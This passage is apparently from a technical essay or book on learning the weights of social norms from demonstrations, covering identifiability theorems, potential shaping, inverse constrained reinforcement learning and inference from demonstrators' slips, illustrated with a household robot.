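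Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything a learner computes from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous as the data. If the trips fit (5, 7) and (50, 7) equally well, a better algorithm cannot use them to determine which is correct. It can only prefer one, as Ng and Russell's heuristic does. The groupings assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the demonstrator behaves, so they describe the most any algorithm could learn.

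### What an optimal demonstrator leaves open

Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy reveals only which actions are best in each state, and nothing else about the reward. Anyone can construct another reward that fits the policy by choosing any value for each state and setting the rewards so that the best actions attain exactly that value and all other actions fall short of it. The shortfall can be any size, as in the café queue.

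The proof assumes that a demonstrator with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them, so an action she never takes must be strictly worse. This assumption excludes the reward that is zero everywhere and the costs of 0 and 1 in the grid, under which pacing would be as good as leaving. For the resident, it only changes the condition on *a* from at least 4 to more than 4. Skalse and colleagues admit that the assumption may be strong, since people often settle into one of several equally good habits.

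Because the shortfalls can vary freely, an optimal policy usually doesn't show which of the other policies is second best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in every environment except those with one state and two actions, some rewards share the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. They do not discuss norms, but their result matters for norm conflicts, which remove the options that keep every norm. The demonstrations may not show how to rank the options that remain.

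Recorded paths contain less information than a policy because they don't cover states the demonstrator never enters. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards in those states can take almost any value, as long as the rewards for going there compensate. For example, the resident never enters the bedroom while her partner is asleep. Her trips would fit a reward function that included something in there worth 1,000 steps to her, as long as the penalty for going through the door was more than 1,006 steps, because the shortcut would also save her 6 steps.

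### Demonstrators who err, and potential shaping

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator errs at random, but makes worse errors less often. In the usual formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−*βd*), where *d* is how much worse the action is than the best one and *β* is a positive number that measures how reliably the demonstrator avoids worse actions. If *β* is 1, an action that is worse by 2 units occurs about 0.135 times as often as the best action. We can therefore use the frequencies to infer how much worse each action is, which we can't learn from an optimal demonstrator's choices, although this inference depends on having the right model of the demonstrator's errors.

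A Boltzmann-rational policy does not completely determine the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that exactly two kinds of change to the reward, alone or combined, leave the policy the same.

One of them, which they call *S′*-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. On the route past the bedroom with the plates, the resident had a 1 per cent chance of stumbling through the door. A penalty of 100 for stumbling has the same expected value as a penalty of 1 for taking the route, whether or not she stumbles, so she would choose the same route under either.

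The other change is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ to each state and adds a term to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*:

*R₂*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R₁*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here *γ* is the discount factor, which multiplies rewards once for each step of delay. The added term is like a loan that the agent receives on entering a state and repays on leaving it. Over a whole path the loans and repayments cancel, except for the repayment on the starting state. That repayment is the same whatever the agent does next, so the added term doesn't change how policies compare.

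Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a three-state example in which an agent can travel from the start to the finish directly or through a halfway point. Suppose the agent's discount factor *γ* is 0.9, and we add 90 to the reward for the first leg of the indirect route and subtract 100 from the reward for the second. The second leg comes one step later, so the agent values the subtraction at 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the two changes cancel. But if a robot learns this altered reward and plans with a discount factor of 0.95, the subtraction counts for 95, and the indirect route looks 5 units worse than it should. With changes of 90,000 and 100,000, it would look 5,000 units worse. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor, however small, can cause errors of this kind, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

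Neither potential shaping nor *S′*-redistribution changes how policies rank in the environment where the demonstrations took place, so unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational resident would solve the tap problem. Boxes in the corridor only remove some of her options, and a robot that knew her ranking of all the options could choose the best of those left.

### Moving to an environment with different effects

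Removing options is a mild change. If actions have even slightly different effects in the new environment, the learned reward may be useless. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to move right ends up directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 point for any of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal, which also averages 1, so the agent behaves identically under both rewards. On a dry floor, where it always lands directly to the right, the first reward gives 1 point for moving right and the second takes 1 away.

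The rewards can be as extreme as we like. For example, rewards of −1,000 for landing directly to the right and 501.5 for each diagonal still average 1 on the slippery floor. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that we can choose any expected reward in the new environment for each action whose effects differ from those in the old one, and some reward function will match these choices while still fitting all the old data. The proof needs only two equations, one for the average reward under the old probabilities and one for the average under the new ones. These equations always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ. The result applies to both optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, and Skalse and Abate show that it is not confined to a few unusual true rewards.

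But the theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. If the reward ignores the next state, nothing can be redistributed between outcomes and the theorem no longer applies. Skalse and colleagues add that this restriction usually reduces the scope for potential shaping too, but Skalse and Abate later found that it removes less than this suggests. If we average the shaping term over the possible next states, it no longer depends on which one occurs, so any Φ can still be used. However, this average uses the old environment's probabilities and may not cancel under new ones. Transfer can therefore still fail for rewards that ignore the next state, though that conclusion appears in neither paper.

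### Known norms with unknown weights

A robot that is given the norms can adjust only the penalty for each violation, so it can't add a penalty for walking past a bedroom door without stumbling. Skalse and colleagues leave rewards of this type, which are weighted sums of known features, to future work. Skalse and Abate show that if ambiguity is harmless across all rewards, it is also harmless across any subset of them. They also show that a proof that ambiguity is harmful may not carry over to a subset, because the subset may exclude the rewards used in the counterexample. The slippery-floor theorem is a proof of harm, so it does not establish that norm weights fail to transfer.

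The inequalities for the behavioural equivalence class determine what remains open. They contain only differences in violation counts between actions, so no behaviour in that environment can reveal a change of weights that leaves every cost difference the same. *S′*-redistribution and potential shaping remain possible only where the violation counts permit them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) samples grids in which some layouts confine the weights to a thin wedge and others leave a wide region, depending on which differences the layout produces rather than on how much feedback the learner gets.

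The most familiar freedom is that all the weights can be multiplied by the same positive number, which holds only if there is no penalty for effort. Kim and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the rewards to add up to 1, a convention that needs no evidence. Scaling never affects which of two norms a robot should break, because the ratio of their weights stays the same.

If no available path can break a norm, its weight appears in none of the inequalities. In a home without pets, for example, a robot may know the norm against letting the cat out and still learn nothing about its weight. A norm's weight also cancels if every path breaks the norm equally often. If the floorboards creak equally on every route at night, the penalty for noise drops out of each comparison. Both weights could be anything from zero upwards, and each could matter in a home with a cat or a quieter route.

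When every path that breaks one norm also breaks another, we can infer only their combined penalty from behaviour. Suppose a robot incurs one penalty for entering the bedroom during the day and another for leaving it, perhaps because the door squeaks both ways. If it always leaves after entering, and we ignore discounting, moving 3 units from the leaving penalty to the entering penalty doesn't change the total for any visit. This is potential shaping, with a potential that depends on whether the robot is in the room. The split does matter when the robot is already inside. If it is recharging in the bedroom when the partner falls asleep, only the leaving penalty affects whether it should go.

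Two norms can also be inseparable on average even if they are never broken at the same time. Suppose that every risky way of carrying the plates is as likely to end in a step on the rug as in a stumble through the bedroom door. The expected penalty then depends only on *a* + *b*, so adding 2 to one weight and subtracting 2 from the other doesn't change it. *S′*-redistribution remains possible here because the two violations are alternative outcomes of one action at fixed odds. A route with different odds would make the two weights distinguishable.

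Even if every change of weights alters some cost difference, weights in the interior of the feasible set can change slightly without making another action best. For example, the pairs (5, 7) and (6, 7) give the rug shortcut costs of 13 and 14, but the detour of 12 steps is better in both cases. An optimal demonstrator's behavior can't rule out such changes, but a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's can, because she would take the shortcut slightly less often if it cost 14 instead of 13.

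The table lists these conclusions, which follow from the inequalities and the theorem about Boltzmann-rational policies. It assumes that the learner knows *β*. If the learner doesn't know *β*, scaling is also open in the third column.

| What can change | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Could it change which norm the robot should break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights by the same factor, if effort costs nothing | Open | Settled | No |
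| The weight of a norm that no path can break | Open | Open | Yes, where a path can break it |
| The division of a combined cost between inseparable norms | Open | Open | Yes, where they separate |
| Weights within the interior of the feasible set | Open | Settled | Yes |

### Which new choices the old inequalities settle

None of these freedoms matters for a robot that stays in the same environment and breaks ties as the demonstrator does. Every set of weights that fits the demonstrations makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, and the robot can follow that policy. An environment here includes which routes are open and what each action does, so a flat becomes a different environment when boxes are put in its corridor.

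Knowing the norms allows some learning to transfer, unlike in the slippery-floor theorem. The resident's trips show that *a* is at least 4. If her weights are the same in any other home with the same norm, a robot there can be sure she would agree to walking 3 extra steps to avoid a rug. She might not agree to 5 extra steps, because *a* might be 4.5.

By Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, a new inequality holds for all the weights that fit the old ones exactly when we can derive it by multiplying the old ones by non-negative numbers, adding them up and, if necessary, weakening the result. For example, from *a* ≥ 4 we can derive *a* ≥ 3 but not *a* ≥ 5.

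To settle a dilemma between the rug and the bedroom when the routes are equally long, the robot needs either *a* − *b* ≥ 0 or *b* − *a* ≥ 0, each of which has a minus sign in front of one weight. The inequalities from the household proof, in which the demonstrator always keeps every norm, have no minus signs in front of the weights, and adding them together cannot produce one. However many homes they come from, demonstrations can help settle the dilemma only if a demonstrator breaks a norm or risks breaking one.

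## Systems that learned norm weights from behaviour

A learning program has to return a weight for every norm, even when the demonstrations leave many of the weights undetermined. Those weights then depend on the program's starting values, a preference its designers built in, or a convention such as letting newer rules override older ones.

### Weights for norms written in logic

The designers of the vacuum robot chose its weights by hand. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), Kasenberg and Scheutz addressed the reverse problem of computing weights from observed behaviour and a list of norms. They write each norm in linear temporal logic, which adds "always", "eventually", "at the next step" and "until" to ordinary logic. The norm against damage becomes "always, the robot is not damaged".

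Some norms depend on what happened earlier. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) describe a robot that should care for a person from when the person asks for care until the person asks it to stop. The person signals only occasionally, so the robot has to remember the last signal. In 500 simulated trials, they gave standard inverse reinforcement learning a description of the current state that left out that signal. In every trial, the learner gave unwanted care or withheld wanted care in 30 to 70 per cent of time steps. Adding the person's current wish to the state would fix this, but designers would already have to know the norm to do so.

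To supply the memory, Kasenberg and Scheutz translate each norm into an automaton, a small machine that changes its internal state in response to what happens at each time step. For the consent norm, it has to keep track of whether the person currently wants care. The planner then works in a combined environment, where each state consists of the physical situation and the state of every automaton. At each step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also chooses, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton, as if the step had not happened, and incurs a cost. If *J* is a set of time steps whose removal leaves a path that satisfies the norm, then

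violation cost = *w* × the smallest possible sum of *γᵗ* over the steps *t* in *J*

where *w* is the norm's weight and *γ* is the discount factor. With four norms, each ordinary action comes in 16 versions, one for every combination of kept and suspended norms. The computing time Kasenberg and Scheutz need therefore grows exponentially with the number of norms.

Inverse norm conflict resolution runs this planner in reverse. As Kasenberg describes it, the algorithm first uses the recorded paths to work out an observed policy, meaning the demonstrator's actions in each combined state. It then searches for weights whose optimal policy is as close as possible to the observed one, as measured by relative entropy (KL divergence), which is zero when two policies are identical. The search uses fixed-point iteration and gradient descent, which both repeatedly improve an initial guess.

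### What the fit returns without norm conflicts

We can infer from this objective that the weights (5, 7), (50, 7) and (0.001, 7) all lead to the same optimal policies for the resident of the first flat, who detours around both the rug and the bedroom. The violation costs don't include effort, and the planner pursues other goals only after minimising those costs, so a path that keeps every norm beats any path that breaks one.

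If the planner breaks ties the same way each time, the divergence from the resident's behaviour is also the same for all three pairs. No small change to the weights reduces the divergence, so gradient descent would return the weights it started with. A version of the algorithm that used a smooth approximation to the optimal policy, in which worse errors are rarer, could keep improving the fit by making the weights larger and larger.

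Even the lower limits of 4 and 6 steps disappear, because this model can learn how norms compare with each other but not how they compare with effort. If the resident crossed the rug to save 9 steps, no positive weight for the rug norm could explain it, since she could have kept both norms.

Norm conflicts do give the algorithm something to fit. When the vacuum robot interrupts a telephone call to warn of broken glass, and then leaves the glass there rather than damage itself, an observer who knows the norms can infer that

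100*w*(dirt) + 0.792*w*(interruption) ≤ *w*(damage)

The 100 accounts for the floor staying dirty forever, and 0.792 is the 80 per cent chance that the person is still on the telephone, discounted by one step. Damage must therefore weigh at least 100 times as much as dirt, and the designers had made it 200 times as much. The weight for interruption is much less certain, because if dirt has weight 1 and damage 200, any interruption weight up to 126 satisfies the inequality, including the designers' choice of 5.

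The weight for injury is even harder to determine. In the scenario where the robot cannot warn anyone, it vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage. If it left the glass there forever, the human would walk into it about 6.5 times on average, after discounting. With a weight of 40 for injury, the penalty would be 260, compared with 200 for damage. Delaying by one step would reduce the damage penalty by 2 but add 5 for the risk of injury. A robot with a weight of 40 would therefore vacuum at once, as the actual robot did with a weight of 40,000. Setting an upper limit on the weight would require observing a robot that accepted some risk of injury for the sake of another norm.

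Kasenberg also has a method for finding the norms themselves, and in several simple simulated environments it recovered norms that explained the observed paths. It favours formulas that are short and that the demonstrator violates less than someone acting at random would. If the demonstrator never violates a norm, the score for this second property depends only on how badly random behaviour would violate the norm, so it doesn't measure the norm's weight. Someone wandering at random through the flat would step on a large rug more often than on a small one, so the score for a norm against stepping on the rug would rise with the rug's size, however little the resident cared about it.

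### Constraints inferred from forgone reward

Researchers in inverse constrained reinforcement learning use a demonstrator's extra effort as evidence of constraints. They usually assume that the learner knows her reward, such as reaching the front door in as few steps as possible, and look for constraints that explain why she takes a longer route. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The learner plans the best path under the constraints it has found so far. If the demonstrator avoids part of that path, the learner marks that part as forbidden and plans again, until its behaviour matches hers.

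Because several sets of constraints can fit the demonstrations equally well, researchers use regularisation, which adds a term to the objective that favours some solutions for reasons other than fit. For example, an algorithm by Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry favours a small set of constraints. It assumes that, before any constraints apply, a path's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. The algorithm looks for constraints that rule out paths with a high total probability, but none of the demonstrated ones, and subtracts a penalty for each state or action it forbids.

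In the flat, suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the only two routes to the front door are the 8-step shortcut across the rug and the 12-step detour. Without constraints, the shortcut would have a probability of 98 per cent. The resident never takes it, so forbidding the rug makes her behaviour much more probable. If the rug instead lies along a wall, so that crossing it takes 10 steps and avoiding it takes 8, the route across the rug has a probability of only 12 per cent even without constraints. Whether the algorithm adds a constraint then depends much more on the size of the penalty, which the designers choose. They can't remove the penalty, because the algorithm could then fit the resident's behaviour perfectly by forbidding everything she never did.

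A ban amounts to an infinite weight, so it can't help a program choose which norm to break when every option breaks one. For example, a program that has banned both the rug and the bedroom has no permitted route to the overflowing tap.

The choice between a ban and a finite penalty also affects behaviour in new environments. Liu, Xu and colleagues give an example in which demonstrators could earn 10 by going through a certain state but always take a longer path that earns 9. Either a ban on the state or a penalty of, say, 1.5 would explain this. If the longer path in another environment earns only 8, a learner with the penalty goes through the state for a net 8.5, while a learner with the ban still takes the longer path. The demonstrators would go through the state if their own penalty were below 2 and take the longer path if it were above 2, but their behaviour shows only that it is at least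 1.

### Penalties added to a known reward

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learns penalties instead of bans. The program subtracts a penalty for each violation from the known reward and predicts how often someone with those penalties would commit that violation. It raises the penalty if the predicted rate is higher than the rate in the demonstrations, and reduces it if the predicted rate is lower. Because the known reward stays fixed, the penalties are in the same units as the reward, just as the resident's weights were in steps.

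Glazier and colleagues tested this on grids where the penalty is 4 for a straight move and about 5.7 for a diagonal one, and the reward for reaching the goal is 10. The demonstrator receives a penalty of 50 for each violation, but the learner doesn't have access to this value. In most of the work, they assume that each action has a 10 per cent chance of failing and being replaced by a random move.

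Random failures can make demonstrations more informative, because the demonstrator has to decide how close to go to a forbidden cell. When she walks beside a row of forbidden cells, three of the eight cells around her are forbidden. If a failed action is equally likely to take her in any direction, each step has a 3.75 per cent chance of ending in one of them. Moving one row further away and coming back later lowers her total reward by about 3.3. This detour is worthwhile if she would otherwise spend two steps beside the forbidden row with a penalty of 50, or about 18 steps with a penalty of 5. Her distance from the row is therefore evidence about the size of the penalty, even if she never enters a forbidden cell.

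The published comparison with Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, however, used grids without random failures, and the true constraints were outright bans. To make the two methods comparable, Glazier and colleagues converted each learned penalty into a probability that a constraint exists. They then counted false positives, constraints that the method infers but the demonstrator does not have, and averaged the counts over ten sets of demonstrations. Their method performed about as well as Scobee and Sastry's.

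Glazier and colleagues gave every penalty in their generated grids the same true value, so their results are good evidence that the method can find constraints, but not that it can rank them. If nobody ever violates a constraint and actions never fail, the program's predicted rate of violations always stays above the observed rate of zero. The program would therefore keep raising the penalty, and the final number would depend on when the designers stopped it.

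*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) combines the learned constraints with a psychological model of choice. In this model, a person attends to one attribute of the options at a time, and attention moves between attributes at random. A student choosing lunch might think about taste 55 per cent of the time and health 45 per cent, and so choose a burrito on some days and a salad on others. If people break norms in this way, a learner must also work out whether a driver who never speeds considers speeding very bad or just thinks about the speed limit more often than other drivers do.

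In practice, engineers sometimes change the weights after fitting them. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses a similar method to fit the weights of a driving cost function for pairs of small vehicles travelling side by side. At each recorded moment, the program generates manoeuvres that the vehicle could have begun and treats the one closest to what the driver did next as the driver's choice. It then finds the non-negative weights that make these choices most probable, with light regularisation.

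The fitted weights give the driver's choice a typical probability of about 3.5 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent if all the weights are equal and 0.8 per cent if every manoeuvre is equally likely. Most of the improvement over chance therefore comes from the choice of costs, and the rest from fitting their weights. Problems that build up over a whole run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place, do not show up in the fit, so several of the planner's weights differ from the fitted ones.

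### Ranking norms by when the system learned them

In *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Deane and Ray (2025) weight constraints by the order in which their system learns them, and later constraints can override earlier ones. The system uses inductive logic programming, which derives general rules from examples, to find constraints that people can read. It also trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error, with each constraint applied as a penalty.

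This is a sensible way to handle exceptions. Suppose the system first learns that cars stay out of the bus lane, and later sees drivers move into the bus lane to let an ambulance pass. It can recognise this as an exception only after it has learned the rule, so it learns the exception second. The exception should also take priority, because the drivers broke the earlier rule. In this case, the order of learning only reflects a ranking that comes from a norm conflict in the demonstrations.

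For norms that never conflict in the demonstrations, ranking by order of learning is only a convention. If the resident of the flat walks to the front door on Monday and to the balcony on Tuesday, the system learns the rug norm first and ranks the bedroom norm above it. If she makes the trips in the opposite order, the ranking is reversed. When the tap overflows, the robot's choice would depend on which trip she happened to make first. A later exception would correct the ranking only for the norms it involves.

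A real exception can also receive too much priority. If the weights depend only on the order in which rules were learned, the rule about ambulances outranks every earlier rule, including one against driving close to pedestrians. But the drivers who entered the bus lane showed only that letting the ambulance pass mattered more than staying out of that lane.

In a simulated traffic environment, Deane and Ray's system learned hard constraints more efficiently and accurately than existing methods. Deane and Ray also found it useful to learn norms that allow exceptions, because the system could keep learning when experts did something that an earlier constraint would have ruled out. Their extended abstract on a related system, *Symplex* (2025), reports that letting a person take part in forming the rules helps the system reach accurate norms sooner.

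Time order is better evidence of which norm takes priority when people state norms in words than when they demonstrate them. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) time-stamps the norms that people have told a system and uses their order to resolve conflicts. Somebody who says "use the front door" in March and "use the back door" in April has probably changed the instruction, but the resident's trip to the balcony on Tuesday doesn't change anything she showed on Monday.

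### Rules learned only from correct driving

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns driving rules from demonstrations that are all correct. The demonstrations come from NuPlan, a collection of human driving in Singapore, Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas. The program uses 63 predefined conditions, such as whether the car is approaching a stop sign, and 20 predefined tests of the car's planned actions, such as whether it stops. It learns how to combine these into rules and where to set numerical thresholds. A planner then proposes 15 trajectories, and the rules score each one between −1 and 1.

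If the program were trained only to give human drivers high scores, it could learn rules that every trajectory satisfies, such as "the car is in its lane or it is not". Xiong and colleagues prevent this with two kinds of regularisation. One gradually tightens the thresholds, for example by raising the minimum safe distance from one metre to two. The other favours "and" over "or", so that a car changing lanes has to be both in a lane and at a safe distance.

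The learned rules depend heavily on how strong this pressure is. In scenes where the car follows another vehicle, all the rules were trivial when Xiong and colleagues switched off either kind of regularisation. When they tightened thresholds at a rate of 10⁻⁷, 90 per cent of the rules were trivial, compared with 40 per cent at 10⁻⁶ and none at 10⁻⁵.

The demonstrations do determine some details. The program learned a comfortable limit of 1.1 for forward acceleration, close to the 1.23 that an earlier study had obtained by asking people. Xiong and colleagues argue that regularisation removes only spurious rules, because the demonstrations keep reinforcing the real ones. But this works only if the demonstrations contain the behaviour that a rule is meant to allow. The program usually learned that a car may exceed the speed limit if it is overtaking. In scenes where drivers rarely overtook,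 regularisation sometimes removed this exception, and the program learned that a car may never exceed the limit.

Another learned rule requires a comfortable ride only when the car is in no danger of a collision. This resembles a priority of safety over comfort, and the program probably learned it from drivers who braked or swerved hard to stay safe. If the data had contained only calm driving, the program would probably have learned that the ride must always be comfortable.

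The learned rules scored 0.92 in simulated driving when other cars followed their recorded paths, compared with 0.90 for rules written by experts and 0.79 for a neural network. When the other cars reacted, the scores were 0.93, 0.91 and 0.81. These scores combine safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort over ordinary scenes, so they are weak evidence of what the car would do if every trajectory broke a rule.

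The scoring formula gives part of the answer. When the program joins two rules with "and", the combined score is the lower of the two. If every trajectory breaks a rule, the planner therefore prefers the one whose worst violation scores closest to zero. The comfort score is the hyperbolic tangent of the difference between the limit and the actual acceleration, so exceeding the limit by 0.5 gives −0.46.

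Suppose the designers used the same formula for the distance by which a car leaves the road. If they measured it in metres, leaving the road by 0.3 metres would score −0.29, and the planner would leave the road rather than brake too hard. If they measured it in centimetres, the same departure would score almost −1, and the planner would brake too hard instead. Drivers who always stay on the road and brake gently would satisfy both versions, so their demonstrations could not show which unit was right.

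## Demonstrators who sometimes slip

Demonstrators who never break a norm leave its weight with no upper limit, but real people sometimes break norms by accident. Somebody thinking about work might step on the rug, or open the bedroom door and remember too late that her partner is asleep. If people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, a robot can learn norm weights by counting mistakes, even if no two norms ever conflict.

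### Calculating weights from violation rates

Suppose the resident of the first flat can take two equally long routes to the front door, and only one of them crosses the rug. Breaking the norm then costs *w* more than keeping it. If she is Boltzmann-rational, her probabilities of keeping and breaking the norm are in the ratio 1 to exp(−*βw*), so

probability of a violation = 1/(1 + exp(*βw*))

*β* measures how reliably the demonstrator avoids serious errors. If *β* is 0, she breaks the norm half the time, whatever its weight. As *β* grows, she breaks it less often.

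Let *β* be 1, and let the weights be 2 for the rug and 4 for the bedroom. She then steps on the rug on 11.9 per cent of occasions and enters the bedroom on 1.8 per cent. A robot that has counted her violations can work backwards from the violation rate *p*:

*βw* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

This gives a weight of 2 for the rug norm and 4 for the bedroom norm. The robot learns that the bedroom norm weighs twice as much, although the resident has never had to choose between the two. The household proof that every ranking remains possible does not apply here, because it covers only demonstrators who always keep every norm.

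Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that a demonstrator's errors can make the difference between learning nothing about the reward and identifying it exactly. Suppose the robot knows that a norm's weight is 2, 4, 8 or 12. A perfectly rational resident keeps the norm in all four cases, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which weight is correct. A Boltzmann-rational resident breaks the norm at a different rate in each case, so her exact rate identifies the weight. Chan and colleagues show that this contrast is possible with any number of candidate rewards. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about Boltzmann-rational policies describes what remains ambiguous for a whole environment.

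Other kinds of error, such as short-sighted planning, can also help. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic under four possible reward settings. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner gained only 0.004 of the 1.386 units of information needed to identify the setting. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake when the reward setting put enough weight on speed. The learner gained 0.696 units from this driver, about enough to narrow four settings down to two. However, the simulation gave the learner information about how far ahead each driver planned.

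### Separating the weight from the demonstrator's reliability

The violation rate depends only on the product *βw*, so a careful demonstrator (high *β*) who cares little about a norm (low *w*) can slip as often as a careless one who cares a lot. For example, rates of 11.9 and 1.8 per cent fit weights of 2 and 4 with *β* = 1, but also weights of 1 and 2 with *β* = 2, or 20 and 40 with *β* = 0.1.

The ratio of the weights is 2 in all these cases, which is enough for the robot to resolve a dilemma between one step on the rug and one entry into the bedroom. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a learner that assumes the wrong *β* multiplies the whole reward by a positive number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

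To find the weights in steps, the robot can compare routes of different lengths. If crossing the rug saves *s* steps, a violation costs only *w* − *s* more than compliance, so

ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) = *β*(*w* − *s*)

Suppose the resident crosses the rug 0.67 per cent of the time when doing so saves no steps, and 26.9 per cent of the time when it saves 4. The left-hand side is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second. It falls by 1 for each step saved, so *β* is 1 and the weight is 5.

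The same reasoning distinguishes (5, 7) from (50, 7), which the resident's original detours could not do. If *β* = 1 and crossing the rug saves 4 steps, a rug weight of 5 gives her only a 4 per cent chance of avoiding the rug ten times in a row. With a weight of 50, she would almost certainly do so.

All of this requires *β* to be the same on every occasion. If she is more careful near the rug than near the bedroom, the robot recovers the ratio of the two products of *β* and weight, not the ratio of the weights. The robot also can't safely infer both her pattern of errors and her weights from the same recordings. Skalse and Abate cite theorems by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about learners that look for the simplest joint explanation of both. Such learners can always find degenerate explanations, for example that the resident never errs and wanted every slip.

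### Grave norms and rare slips

With *β* = 1, a norm of weight 8 produces about one slip in 3,000 opportunities, and a norm of weight 12 about one in 163,000. Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how precisely one observation can determine an unknown number. A small increase in *w* lowers the violation rate by *βp*(1 − *p*) per unit, and the variance of a single observation is *p*(1 − *p*). The information is the square of the first divided by the second:

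information per opportunity = *β*²*p*(1 − *p*)

For rare slips, this is roughly proportional to *p*, so a robot learns most slowly about the most serious norms. The table shows how long the robot would have to watch to estimate a weight with a standard error of 0.5, assuming ten opportunities a day.

| Weight (*β* = 1) | Chance of a violation | Information per opportunity | Opportunities needed | Time needed |
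|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.105 | 38 | 4 days |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 226 | 23 days |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.00034 | 12,000 | 3 years |
| 12 | 1 in 163,000 | 0.000006 | 650,000 | 178 years |

In every row, the robot has to see four or five slips.

Ranking two norms takes less time than measuring both. If the weights are 8 and 12, then 15,000 opportunities for each norm would produce about five slips on the lighter one and probably none on the heavier. If the weights were equal, the chance that all five slips would fall on that same norm would be 1 in 32. The time needed for a ranking depends mainly on the lighter norm. But the robot still wouldn't know whether the heavier norm weighs one and a half times as much or fifty times. It would need that ratio to choose between breaking the heavier norm once and the lighter norm twice, where the true weights favour breaking the heavier one.

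A fleet of robots could observe 650,000 opportunities quickly by watching many people. But people differ, and those who slip most largely determine the pooled violation rate. If half the people give a norm a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of 12, the pooled rate is 6 per cent. A robot that treated them as one person would infer a weight of 2.8, far below the average of 7.

### When nobody slips

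If the demonstrator violates the norm with probability *p* at each opportunity, the likelihood of the robot seeing no violations in *n* opportunities is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Raising the norm's weight makes *p* smaller, so the likelihood keeps rising towards 1. A program that searches for the most likely weight therefore can't find one, because a larger weight always fits the record better.

A Bayesian learner avoids this by combining the likelihood with a prior, the probabilities it gave to different weights before it saw any demonstrations. Its estimate then depends mostly on the prior. Suppose *β* is 1 and the learner has seen 1,000 opportunities without a slip. If its prior made every weight up to 100 equally likely, the average weight after updating is about 54. With an upper limit of 1,000, it is about 504. With an exponential prior that has a mean of 10, it is about 17.

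Unlike repeated five-minute waits in the café, longer records without slips raise the lower limit on a norm's weight, but slowly. After 1,000 opportunities without a slip, the robot can be 95 per cent confident that the weight is at least 5.8, and after 10,000 that it is at least 8.1. Each tenfold increase in opportunities adds about 2.3. If the resident has passed the rug 10,000 times and the bedroom 1,000 times without a slip, the rug has the higher limit only because she passes it more often. Ranking the norms by these limits would be the same mistake as ranking them by her longest detours.

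### Slips that come from forgetting

So far, the demonstrator has slipped only because she imperfectly avoids penalties she knows about. She might also slip because she fails to notice that a norm applies. Suppose that *β* is 1 and that the true weights are 4 for the rug and 8 for the bedroom. The resident always notices the rug, but her partner's shifts vary, and on 6 per cent of occasions she forgets that anyone is asleep. She then has no reason to prefer either of two equally long routes, so she goes through the bedroom half the time.

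She steps on the rug on 1.8 per cent of occasions and enters the bedroom on 3.0 per cent. A robot that attributes every slip to Boltzmann errors infers weights of 4.0 and 3.5, and so ranks the rug above the bedroom. When the tap overflows, the robot wakes her partner to spare the rug. More data would only make it more confident in the wrong ranking.

Forgetting also sets a ceiling on the weights that a robot can infer. If lapses cause one violation per 1,000 opportunities for every norm, the robot would infer 6.62 for a weight of 8, 6.90 for a weight of 12, and only 6.91 for an infinite weight. Norms that differ greatly in importance would therefore seem almost equal.

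Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice. In their grid, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10 and hitting a parked car loses 100. A car on ice slides sideways with probability 0.4. They recorded 100 trips and gave them to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which could adjust the discount rate, a rate of purely random actions, a bonus for driving on ice between cones, and *β*.

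The best-fitting model did not reproduce the driver's behavior. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the model crossed the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes never reached the goal. The program could represent inattention only as noise or as a liking for ice, and neither fitted the driver's behavior.

Banerjee and colleagues then inferred the attention biases of 1,000 simulated drivers, this time using the correct model of attention. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but those about parked cars less reliably. In their model, people attend to the things that would be worst to overlook, so drivers tend to notice parked cars regardless of their bias. This gives some hope for learning norm weights, because people may forget serious norms less often than trivial ones. But the researchers gave their program the true rewards for cones, cars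 and the goal, whereas a robot learning norms has to infer such rewards.

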